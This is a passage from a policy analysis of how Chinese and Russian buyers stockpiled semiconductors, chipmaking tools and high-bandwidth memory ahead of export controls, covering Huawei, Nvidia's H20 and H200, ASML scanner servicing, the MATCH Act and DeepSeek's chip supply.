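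Egorov and colleagues found that Russia's imports of products sanctioned after April 2022 fell before the sanctions took effect. In the months before a sanction, imports of the product from the sanctioning country were on average 34% lower than the comparison predicted, and after it took effect they were 47% lower. Once one government had sanctioned a product, imports of it also fell from countries that had sanctioned other goods but never that product. The researchers estimate that these sanctions, and the fear of more, reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion over two years, and that two-thirds of this loss was in trade that the supplying country still allowed.

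Russian buyers had good reason to stockpile, so the sellers' behavior probably explains the fall. Egorov and colleagues suggest that exporters were winding down their business with Russia and saw little point in investing in customers they were about to lose. Some buyers got around this by importing the same products through countries such as China and Turkey, and these imports rose before the first sanctions on those products.

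ASML and Tokyo Electron were willing to sell to Chinese chipmakers because their customers elsewhere had cut back and no war had made trade with China disreputable. An expected control can therefore raise or lower trade, depending on whether sellers rush to fill orders or leave the market early. A government that wants to limit stockpiling could try to influence sellers as well as shorten the warning period.

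### How much of the surge was stockpiling?

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that early buying is the most likely explanation for China's large equipment purchases. Its best evidence is the sellers' own statements. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch equipment maker, said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably buy less soon. A month later a Lam executive said that customers in China had stocked up over several years. CSIS infers that many machines were still waiting to be installed, which would make them a stockpile in the strict sense.

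Some of the toolmakers told the House committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, so they used the free capacity to ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. The companies have an interest in making their sales to China look routine, but the 13% fall in their sales elsewhere supports their claim that other customers cut spending. The earlier Chinese orders could still have been stockpiling. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, so a Chinese chipmaker that ordered in 2021 may already have been worried about its supply.

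New factories for older chips could also explain the purchases, and the rise in dry scanner sales fits this explanation. Government money helped to pay for the factories. State-owned companies provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and the committee cites an estimate of $73 billion in direct state funding for the chip industry between 2014 and 2021. Sales to China were also growing before the controls. CSIS found that the three American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016. Subsidies and stockpiling can overlap, though, because a government that fears a ban may pay for factories sooner.

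The committee's totals put China's spending with the five toolmakers at about $23 billion in 2022 and $38 billion in 2024. How much of the 2024 spending was unusual depends heavily on what China would have spent without any fear of controls, which is unknown. The table shows the result under four assumptions.

| Assumed change in China's normal spending | Normal spending in 2024 | Unusual spending in 2024 |
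|---|---|---|
| Falls 13% over two years, like the rest of the world | $20 billion | $18 billion |
| Stays level | $23 billion | $15 billion |
| Grows 10% a year | $28 billion | $10 billion |
| Grows 20% a year | $33 billion | $5 billion |

Normal growth of 29% a year would explain the entire increase. The first row is hard to believe for a country with so many subsidized factories under construction, and the last two seem more realistic. The stricter estimate by Bonnet and colleagues implies a similar amount. Their figure of $11.5 billion a year would fall to a little over $6 billion if it shrank in the same proportion as their percentage estimate, though it covers a different period and set of sellers.

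Even that amount includes machines that replaced American ones and went straight into use. Stockpiling was therefore probably worth several billion dollars a year at its peak, but less than half of the $15 billion increase. This estimate is based on imperfect comparisons, and a count of uninstalled machines could show that it is wrong. The toolmakers could provide much of that count because their engineers help install the equipment.

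## Three cases of chip stockpiling: Huawei's processors, high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's H20

National trade figures suggest that Chinese buyers hurried their purchases, but they don't show what the buyers did with the goods. Three cases involving particular chips give more detail: the processors Huawei bought in 2019 and 2020, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Chinese companies bought in 2024, and the H20 chips they ordered from Nvidia in 2025. Many of the figures for these cases are rough because they come from unnamed sources or a single research firm.

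### Huawei's processors, 2019 to 2020

After the Entity List cut Huawei off from many American chips in May 2019, Huawei designed replacements for TSMC to make. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, industry sources said American companies were losing sales mainly because of these replacements. Higher sales of the replacements made officials more likely to target TSMC.

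Huawei's 5G base stations depended on a chip it designed itself, the Tiangang. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that TSMC began making more of these chips in late 2019 and had shipped over 2 million by the September 2020 cutoff (*Huawei out-hustles Trump by stockpiling chips needed for China 5G*, carried by Nation Thailand, 2020). At one point Huawei's orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand.

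Huawei also placed a $700 million order with TSMC in the week before the May 2020 rule, according to Taiwanese press reports cited in Park's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period*. An industry expert told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the order covered about half a year's supply. Huawei may not have received all of it, because the savings clause covered only chips already in production on May 15, and TSMC could probably have started only part of such a large order in a week. *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reported that TSMC stopped processing new Huawei orders on May 15.

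Huawei's stock of phone chips was much smaller relative to its needs. Another expert told Global Times that Huawei had about 10 million Kirin 9000 processors, enough for half a year. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, said this was enough for only a limited run of Huawei's flagship Mate 40 phone, and only if Huawei had all the other parts. At Huawei's 2019 rate of 240 million phones a year, 10 million processors would have lasted about 15 days.

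In August 2020 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said the company's phones had no chip supply, Fortune reported. Huawei could still buy ready-made processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, until the Commerce Department blocked those purchases ten days later.

The base-station chips lasted much longer. Huawei's claim that it could supply Chinese networks through at least 2021 is believable. China had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei had won more than half of the state-owned carriers' orders in 2020. If each station used three Tiangang chips, 2 million chips would have supplied Huawei for nearly two years at that rate. Huawei was also short of less important parts. The Chinese substitutes made its stations use more power, and Huawei promised to pay the carriers for part of the extra electricity.

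Huawei's network business held up in 2021, although a Counterpoint analyst had warned in Fortune that the company would quickly lose the 5G market without TSMC. Its phone business shrank sharply, and its total revenue fell by 28.5%. By early 2023 Huawei hoped to sell just 30 million phones that year. Part of the decline was deliberate. CSIS notes that Huawei saved its chips for network equipment and premium phones by selling its Honor phone brand and a server business.

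SMIC, China's substitute for TSMC, was selling 7-nanometer chips by July 2022 and perhaps a year earlier. These were the same generation as the Tiangang, but they were relatively simple chips for mining cryptocurrency. The first Huawei phone with a SMIC-made 7-nanometer processor, the Mate60 Pro, went on sale in August 2023, almost three years after TSMC's last shipment. The Kirin 9000 stock covered about six months of that gap. The Tiangang stock could have lasted until SMIC was able to make a similar chip, although it is unclear when Huawei switched to SMIC.

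### High-bandwidth memory, 2024

Press reports gave Chinese companies at least four months' warning of the American controls on HBM. Grunewald and Akula (2026) say in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that the US government had been signaling the controls for nine months.

Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM by the compliance deadline at the end of December, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. Grunewald and Akula think those 7 million were probably worth over $1 billion. Memory takes months to make, so Samsung must already have had most of them in stock or in production when BIS announced the rule.

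In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, an interview with Welch and Schneider (2024), Dylan Patel explained why BIS might have allowed the delay. Samsung was struggling to sell HBM to Nvidia, and China accounted for about 30% of its HBM sales. Other large customers wanted newer generations, so Samsung had little hope of selling its older stacks elsewhere. BIS had given TSMC 120 days in 2020 for a similar reason. On the day of the announcement, Schneider predicted that planes full of memory would fly to China over the holidays.

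Most Chinese companies could lawfully buy HBM until the deadline, but since August 2020 suppliers had needed a license to sell Huawei any chips made with American technology. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's Chinese customers passed their memory on to Huawei. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes the buying as legal but adds that Huawei may have used shell companies. The delay made the stockpile larger, and weak enforcement of the older Huawei rules probably did too.

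Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. The rule did not cover memory already built into a chip, so Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung memory loosely to simple processors, and buyers in China could then remove it. Patel and colleagues believe this trade has stopped, but they do not rule out other smuggling.

### Where Huawei got its logic dies

Huawei also needed logic dies, and it obtained many of them by breaking the rules. Intermediaries ordered the dies from TSMC without revealing who they were for. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' work, says that one intermediary, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, bought about $500 million of wafers. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million dies for these orders, while Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million.

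TSMC had needed a license to make chips for Huawei since 2020, so this was not advance buying. Better checks on TSMC's customers might have prevented it, but shorter notice would not have. A January 2025 rule tightened those customer checks.

Each Ascend 910C uses two dies and eight stacks of memory, so the larger estimate of 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million chips, and 13 million stacks for 1.6 million. Industry sources told CSIS that about a quarter of 910Cs fail during packaging, when Huawei joins the dies and the memory. At that rate, there would be enough dies for about 1.1 million working chips and enough memory for 1.2 million, so the two stockpiles nearly matched. Memory became the scarcer part as SMIC made more dies of its own.

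### Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, up from 507,000 in 2024. They thought it could have made 1,175,000 with enough memory. The memory shortage therefore reduced Huawei's output by about 370,000 chips, almost a third of its potential, even though it was drawing on the stockpile.

The 805,000 chips included 653,000 910Cs. Allowing for packaging failures, these would have used about 7 million stacks of memory, as many as Samsung reportedly shipped in the four weeks before the deadline. If these estimates are right, Samsung shipped enough memory during the 29-day legal lag for a year's production of Huawei's best AI chip at the time. The lag itself probably had a smaller effect, because buyers who had read the press reports might otherwise have taken delivery earlier, and some of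 the memory went to companies other than Huawei.

When running trained models, a 910C has about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, according to CSIS. The 653,000 chips were therefore equivalent to about 390,000 H100s for running models, and to fewer for training them. But few AI models ran on Ascend chips at first, and many of the chips sat underused in early 2025.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei would then depend mainly on CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C processors. Without the memory limit, they thought Huawei could make more than 5 million.

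Later estimates for 2026 were higher. In February, Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese companies could make enough HBM for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Epoch AI's estimate is higher still, but it assumes the use of leftover foreign memory. These are all plans or forecasts, and the size of Huawei's remaining stock could explain much of the difference between them.

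News reports from the second half of 2026 suggest memory was still scarce. Huawei raised the price of its new Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000, as HBM became more expensive, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a much newer generation than the stockpiled memory. In October, CXMT was preparing for larger production even though only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

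According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was selling chips with its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer. If a Chinese factory makes the memory, a substitute is arriving about two years after the ban. If it comes from abroad, Huawei is still relying on old stock or smuggling.

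Most public figures for the HBM stockpile come originally from SemiAnalysis, which wants stricter controls, and they have changed as others repeated them. Grunewald and Akula write that Huawei and the Chinese search company Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the final 7 million, but Patel and colleagues' figures imply that 4.4 million came from Samsung and the rest through other channels. CSIS's own industry sources said only that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of production, which supports the general picture but not the exact numbers.

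### Nvidia's H20, 2025

By early April 2025, a little over two months after the first report of possible limits on the H20, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than $16 billion worth of the chips on order, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP put the orders at about 1.3 million chips, and China already had roughly 1 million.

These orders may not strictly have been a stockpile, because Chinese companies would have wanted many H20s even without the threat of a ban. They needed more chips to run trained models, and IFP calculated that the H20 does this 20% faster than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. The press reports gave them a reason to order sooner, but it is impossible to tell how much of the $16 billion was due to that.

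IFP called on BIS to send a letter stopping the sales shortly before Nvidia disclosed that BIS had done so. Rules already banned the use of these chips in Chinese supercomputers, and IFP calculated that the buyers would have had to spread 1.3 million H20s over about 500 data centers to stay within the limits. It thought the buyers were far more likely to build a few large data centers.

The warning period was probably too short for Nvidia to make chips for new orders. If an H20 takes roughly 120 days to make, as Huawei's chips did, a buyer who ordered in February could have received only chips Nvidia had already made or started. Chinese companies still had the H20s delivered earlier.

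Those earlier deliveries mattered more than the HBM stockpile. By IFP's and CSIS's figures, an H20 is about twice as fast as a 910C at running trained models. The 1 million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped to China in 2024 could therefore do about as much of that work as 2 million 910Cs, while the 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks were enough for only 1.6 million 910Cs, before accounting for packaging failures. Most of these H20s were sold before there was any public sign of a control on the chip, so hurrying to limit last-minute buying would not have stopped those sales.

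The ban was also short. Patel and colleagues report that by September 2025 the US government had agreed to let Nvidia resume sales, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to get China to restart exports of rare earth materials and magnets. Later that year President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. A company that had paid extra for H20s in early 2025 would have regretted at least part of the purchase if it could get H200s.

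### Nvidia's sales to China in 2026

Chinese companies had difficulty getting H200s. After BIS loosened its licensing policy in January 2026, the US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips also had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them. Nvidia had shipped the first H200s by late August but still expected no data center revenue from China (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

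On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, but did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue that quarter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its revenue from Chinese customers was $17 billion, an average of more than $4 billion a quarter.

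The Chinese government was limiting purchases too, to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales had covered all 600,000, the price would have been $4,000 per chip, a third of what an H20 cost. Most of the chips in Hong Kong were therefore probably not part of those sales.

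Chinese companies had good reasons to stockpile chips in 2026. They were short of computing power, and the US Congress was considering new limits on chip sales. Beijing held the companies back to protect demand for Chinese chips, even though Huawei could not get enough memory to meet that demand. The chips in Hong Kong could still serve as a reserve if Beijing decided to let them into mainland China.

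### Which missing part set the limit

The table compares the stockpiles by what limited their use and what replaced them. It lists Huawei's phone chips and base-station chips separately because their results were so different.

| Stockpile | What set the limit | How long it lasted | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's base-station chips | Minor parts, whose substitutes used more power | Through 2021, by Huawei's account | SMIC could make chips of the same generation by 2021 or 2022 |
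| Huawei's phone chips | The main processor | About half a year for the flagship phone | SMIC's processor, August 2023 |
| HBM | Memory, as SMIC made more dies | About one to two years | CXMT's HBM, still in small quantities in late 2026 |
| H20s | American licenses | Still in use | Huawei's chips, which were short of memory |

Two million chips could protect most of Huawei's network business, because each base station needs only a few chips and then serves customers for years. Five times as many processors could not save its phone business, which needs a new one for every phone it sells. AI chips are more like base stations, because customers keep the ones they have even when Huawei runs out of memory and makes fewer new ones.

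The time a stockpile provides is useful only if a substitute is being developed. SMIC had been working on the process it used for the Mate60 Pro since at least early 2020, before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. CXMT bought years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024, while Chinese companies were stockpiling foreign HBM. Both companies started while foreign supply was still available, but starting early did not guarantee that a replacement would be ready in time, as Huawei's phone business showed.

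Shorter notice would probably have reduced the HBM stockpile the most, because so much of the memory arrived after the announcement. It would have reduced Huawei's 2020 stockpile less, since TSMC had been making extra base-station chips for months before the rule, and it would not have affected the dies TSMC made for intermediaries. It also would not have stopped SMIC and CXMT from developing substitutes, as long as they could keep buying foreign machines. SMIC's 7-nanometer production relied on ASML scanners it had acquired before the Dutch controls, so stockpiled machines helped to replace the chips Huawei could no longer buy.

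## Chipmaking machines already installed, and control over their servicing

A scanner that a Chinese factory bought in 2024 may still be printing chips in the 2030s, when AI chips from the same year will be too old to train leading models. Immersion scanners hold their value unusually well in China because factories there cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that would replace them.

Scanners need regular servicing from their manufacturer. A government that can cut off spare parts and engineers may be able to reduce the number of working machines in a stockpile years after the sale.

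### From scanners to chips

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they later cut into dies. In each lithography step, a scanner prints one pattern across the wafer. An immersion scanner cannot print the finest patterns of a 7-nanometer chip in a single pass, so the factory splits each one over two to four passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Output then follows from a simple formula, in which yield is the share of dies that work:

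working dies per year = scanners × passes per day × 365 ÷ passes per wafer × dies per wafer × yield

The table applies it to one scanner that does nothing but print 7-nanometer AI chips.

| | Middle case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed (wafers per hour) | 275 | 275 |
| Average output as a share of rated speed | 60% | 40% |
| Passes per day | 3,960 | 2,640 |
| Immersion passes per wafer | 40 | 100 |
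| Finished wafers per day | 99 | 26 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 80 |
| Yield | 40% | 20% |
| Working dies per year | 1,160,000 | 154,000 |
| Finished AI chips per year | 434,000 | 58,000 |

The speed is the South China Morning Post's figure for ASML's NXT:1980Di, a model from 2015. The shares in the second row are guesses that allow for repairs and idle time. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) write that a 7-nanometer chip needs more than 80 lithography steps and has about a dozen layers that need multi-patterning. They don't say how many steps need an immersion scanner. The middle case assumes three immersion passes for each of the dozen layers and a few passes for other layers. The low case assumes that every step uses an immersion scanner.

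A wafer holds about 80 dies of 6.5 square centimeters each. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's 7-nanometer process has 0.14 defects per square centimeter, according to Tom's Hardware. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−0.14 × 6.5), or 40%. The low yield is Fedasiuk and Torres's figure for SMIC's harder 5-nanometer process. The last row assumes two dies per chip and a 25% failure rate in packaging, as with Huawei's 910C.

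Fedasiuk and Torres report that Huawei aims to produce 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. On these assumptions, printing them would take two scanners in the middle case and 11 in the low case. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so machines Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometer wafers, which would also be more than enough to meet the target.

Scanners therefore probably don't limit China's output of AI chips today. Many of them print memory or older chips, and a 7-nanometer factory also needs advanced etching, coating and measuring machines, which export controls cover too. Huawei has also been short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The large number of scanners matters more for the future, because China could greatly expand its AI chip output without importing another.

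### How many scanners China has

Chinese chipmakers had about 343 immersion DUV scanners at the start of 2026, according to an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to stop all exports of such machines to China. Shilov reported in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026) that 270 of them can make 7-nanometer chips. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) explains that CTS counted machines delivered since 2012, so the total may include some that no longer work.

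The 270 machines are all from ASML's NXT:1980i series. They can align one pattern with another to within 2.5 nanometers, as multi-patterning requires, but many of them may never have printed a 7-nanometer chip. CTS also counted 22 of the newer NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. WinFuture gives a total of 296 for the three models, although the individual counts add up to 298.

CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. WinFuture notes that ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to check this, but other figures fit reasonably well. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and 70% of them went to China, which also gives 90. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts China's imports at about 180 machines from 2021 to 2024, and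 TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a count of 95 for 2025. Those two figures leave 68 machines for 2012 to 2020, which is plausible. Both sources refer only to "DUV" machines, but their counts almost certainly exclude dry scanners, since ASML's records imply that China bought nearly 250 scanners of all kinds in 2024 alone.

If the estimate for 2025 is right, the Dutch license requirement of September 2024 hardly reduced deliveries of the NXT:1980i in its first full year. The Dutch government can still approve individual sales.

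A 2023 interview with ASML's Chinese branch gave an older figure of about 1,400 ASML machines in China. That figure covers DUV scanners of every kind as well as machines that measure wafers, so it doesn't contradict the 343. Another number from the interview, 600, was mistranslated, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) added a correction explaining that it was ASML's target for yearly production capacity worldwide.

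### What servicing involves

Engineers who service a scanner replace worn parts, realign the machine and update its software. The parts include sensors, lenses and the wafer stage, which moves the wafer under the light and must stop in almost exactly the same place on every pass. Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does it on site. According to TMTPost (2023), ASML had 12 warehouses and logistics centers, a repair center and more than 1,600 employees in mainland China in 2023.

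According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, ASML is allowed to maintain machines in China but not to upgrade them beyond narrow limits. The article describes how Chinese factories get around these limits by buying stages, optical parts and sensors on secondary markets and hiring independent engineers to install them. Some of the parts come from scanners that dealers dismantled abroad. Officials have trouble policing this trade because replacement parts and upgrades can look alike.

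These factories can evidently do some of ASML's work themselves. It is less clear whether they could do all of it for hundreds of machines, since they have so far been able to rely on ASML for routine maintenance.

### How fast output would fall

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the fleet could run indefinitely with servicing, but they don't estimate how quickly it would decline without servicing. If ASML stopped its maintenance visits, every scanner would be overdue within about six months, though an overdue scanner may still work. The table shows how many of the 270 machines would remain at three hypothetical rates of loss.

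| Scanners lost each month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 239 | 212 | 148 |
| 3% | 187 | 130 | 43 |
| 10% | 76 | 22 | Fewer than 1 |

Even if China lost 3% of its scanners a month, after five years it would still have far more than Huawei's 2026 target requires. Owners could use the best machines for AI chips and strip others for parts, so production of older chips would suffer first. Moving machines and parts around like this would be harder if the scanners belonged to rival companies, or if the ban applied only to some factories and the rest needed their machines.

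A servicing ban could lower the yield of AI chips long before it stopped the machines. Suppose worn parts and poor alignment doubled the number of defects, to 0.28 per square centimeter. The yield of the large AI dies would drop from 40% to 16%, cutting output by three-fifths even if every scanner kept running. The yield of a one-square-centimeter phone processor would fall much less, from 87% to 76%.

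The nearest precedent is the American rule of October 2022 that limited Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories. SMIC still made the processor for Huawei's Mate60 Pro the following year. But the rule was a mild test, because the Netherlands and Japan did not fully match the American controls. McGuire (2025) told Congress that advanced Chinese factories could still get parts and servicing from these allies, which helped them maintain their existing machines.

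### The servicing ban in the MATCH Act

According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, the April versions of the MATCH Act would have banned repairs and technical assistance at factories owned by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, which together make processors and memory. The December version would only require American permission for such servicing, so its effect would depend on how often officials granted it.

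Supporters of a servicing ban disagree about what it should cover. CTS would restrict parts and maintenance for machines in advanced factories. Fedasiuk and Torres would base the ban on what a machine can do, regardless of who owns it, because otherwise a company that officials have not yet identified could keep capable scanners running. Their version would be harder to evade, but it would cut off servicing to factories that make chips for cars and household appliances.

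The Dutch government could ban the servicing directly, since ASML, which does the work, is a Dutch company. Fedasiuk and Torres suggest that, if it refuses, the United States extend its foreign direct product rules to the American parts and software that ASML uses in servicing. ASML depends on a Californian subsidiary, Cymer, for its light sources. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that past violations also provide a legal basis for a ban, since advanced Chinese factories have probably obtained some equipment illegally and made chips for restricted companies such as Huawei.

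Other European leaders share the Dutch trade minister's objection to Washington making the decision for them. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, and on November 30 the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made a similar point in Beijing. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online that opposes the bill, reports these statements. TrendForce, citing the Dutch site NU.nl, reports heavy Dutch lobbying against the bill in Washington.

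ASML also has a financial interest in servicing machines it has already sold. Servicing and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company could face Chinese retaliation as well. In April the Chinese government issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, and ASML has staff and warehouses within that government's reach.

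### China's own scanners

China began producing its own immersion scanners in 2026. The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five for testing in factories by the end of July.

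Neither the company nor its customers have published the machine's speed or precision. It reportedly prints 28-nanometer features in one pass and could reach 7 nanometers with multi-patterning. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype, from one of the teams Aishengna absorbed, to a 2008 ASML model. Many key parts still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at Japanese suppliers. So for now, an export control on those parts could also stop China's replacement for ASML's scanners.

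AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, expected in June 2026 that Chinese scanners would be making 7-nanometer chips on a commercial scale between 2032 and 2038. One of its methods treated China's 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7 nanometers eight years later, and TSMC started commercial production with such machines after 11 years, so at the same pace China would get there between 2033 and 2036. The group says stolen designs, hired ASML engineers or better AI could shorten the wait. The July production news doesn't change the forecast much, because the group already knew of plans for mass production in 2027 and was predicting large-scale use at 7 nanometers, which is much harder.

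Some critics think export controls are bringing that date forward. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, said the controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography" (quoted in Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic scanners because ASML's were better. But a new scanner improves mainly through use on real wafers, which takes up factory time and ruins some chips. A servicing ban would give factories a strong reason to accept those losses, even if they already had all the scanners they needed.

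A servicing ban would speed up China's effort to make its own chipmaking equipment, but Beijing was already pushing hard for this. Since the end of 2025 it has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. Domestic suppliers' share of all equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, though in lithography it was only 18%, mostly for less advanced work. The bigger risk may be to later controls, because the Netherlands and the United States will lose their influence over both sales and repairs once Chinese scanners are good enough.

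### A second round of stockpiling, of parts

Unlike a sales ban, a servicing ban can affect machines already installed, but chipmakers that expect it have reason to stockpile parts. The MATCH Act has been public since April, and the 150 days it allows for negotiations with allies would give chipmakers more time to prepare. Each scanner has been due for its six-month maintenance at least once since April, and owners can request another visit shortly before the ban takes effect.

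Spare parts are easier to hide than scanners, which weigh many tons and come from very few factories. But it is harder to choose which parts to stockpile, because one missing part can stop a machine and the owner has to guess what will wear out over several years. Spare sensors don't help if the wafer stage fails. Engineers' visits, like rented computing time, cannot be stored, although a factory can hire former ASML employees.

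While the governments negotiate, ASML could limit deliveries of parts to the usual rate and ask for each worn part back before sending a new one. The limit would have to cover ASML's warehouses in China, since Beijing might not let the company remove parts stored there.

The Dutch government could prevent most of this stockpiling by requiring licenses for servicing with almost no notice, as it did for two models of scanner in September 2024. The United States would have to persuade the Dutch privately to do this, but the public fight over the MATCH Act has made that harder and given Chinese factories months to prepare.

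## Forecasting a rival's AI capabilities after a delayed control

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model, and reported that training it had cost $5.6 million. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, put V3 at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons through problems step by step, and American technology stocks fell. By then the United States had been restricting sales of AI chips to China for more than two years, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Whether they were right depends partly on when DeepSeek got its chips.

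### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had another of 50,000 H800s, according to Heim and Huang in *The Rise of DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, a January 2025 essay also published by RAND. The A100s were probably not a stockpile, because buyers had no specific public warning before controls on the chip began in August 2022. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Press reports of a coming ban appeared in June 2023, so DeepSeek may have rushed some of its orders.

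DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous work. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. Heim and Huang point out that this figure covers only the final training run and excludes staff, data, buildings and earlier experiments. Researchers at the University of Virginia calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the result on that hardware, but they could not confirm that DeepSeek had used it. The university's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) adds that nobody can yet reliably determine from a finished model which chips trained it.

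If DeepSeek did have 50,000 H800s, it could have done V3's whole training run in 56 hours. Even if it had lost 2% of them each month after sales stopped, it would still have had almost 38,000 when it released V3 fourteen months later. That is about 18 times as many as the run needed. So V3 is very weak evidence of whether the October 2023 control worked, because no control on new sales could have shrunk the cluster enough by then to prevent the run.

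### Two readings of DeepSeek's success

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American companies with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, whereas Chinese engineers have to find more efficient methods. Once China can also make its own advanced chips, it will already have those methods. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a milder version of this view. According to a CSET summary, they thought limits on computing had probably prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations, such as its memory management.

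Heim and Huang thought it was too early to judge the controls. They argued that serious restrictions began only in October 2023, since the H800 was about as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still using data centers built before then, and the real test would come when they had to expand or replace them. Heim and Huang also doubted that scarcity explained DeepSeek's efficiency, because finding an efficient method takes many failed experiments, which need chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

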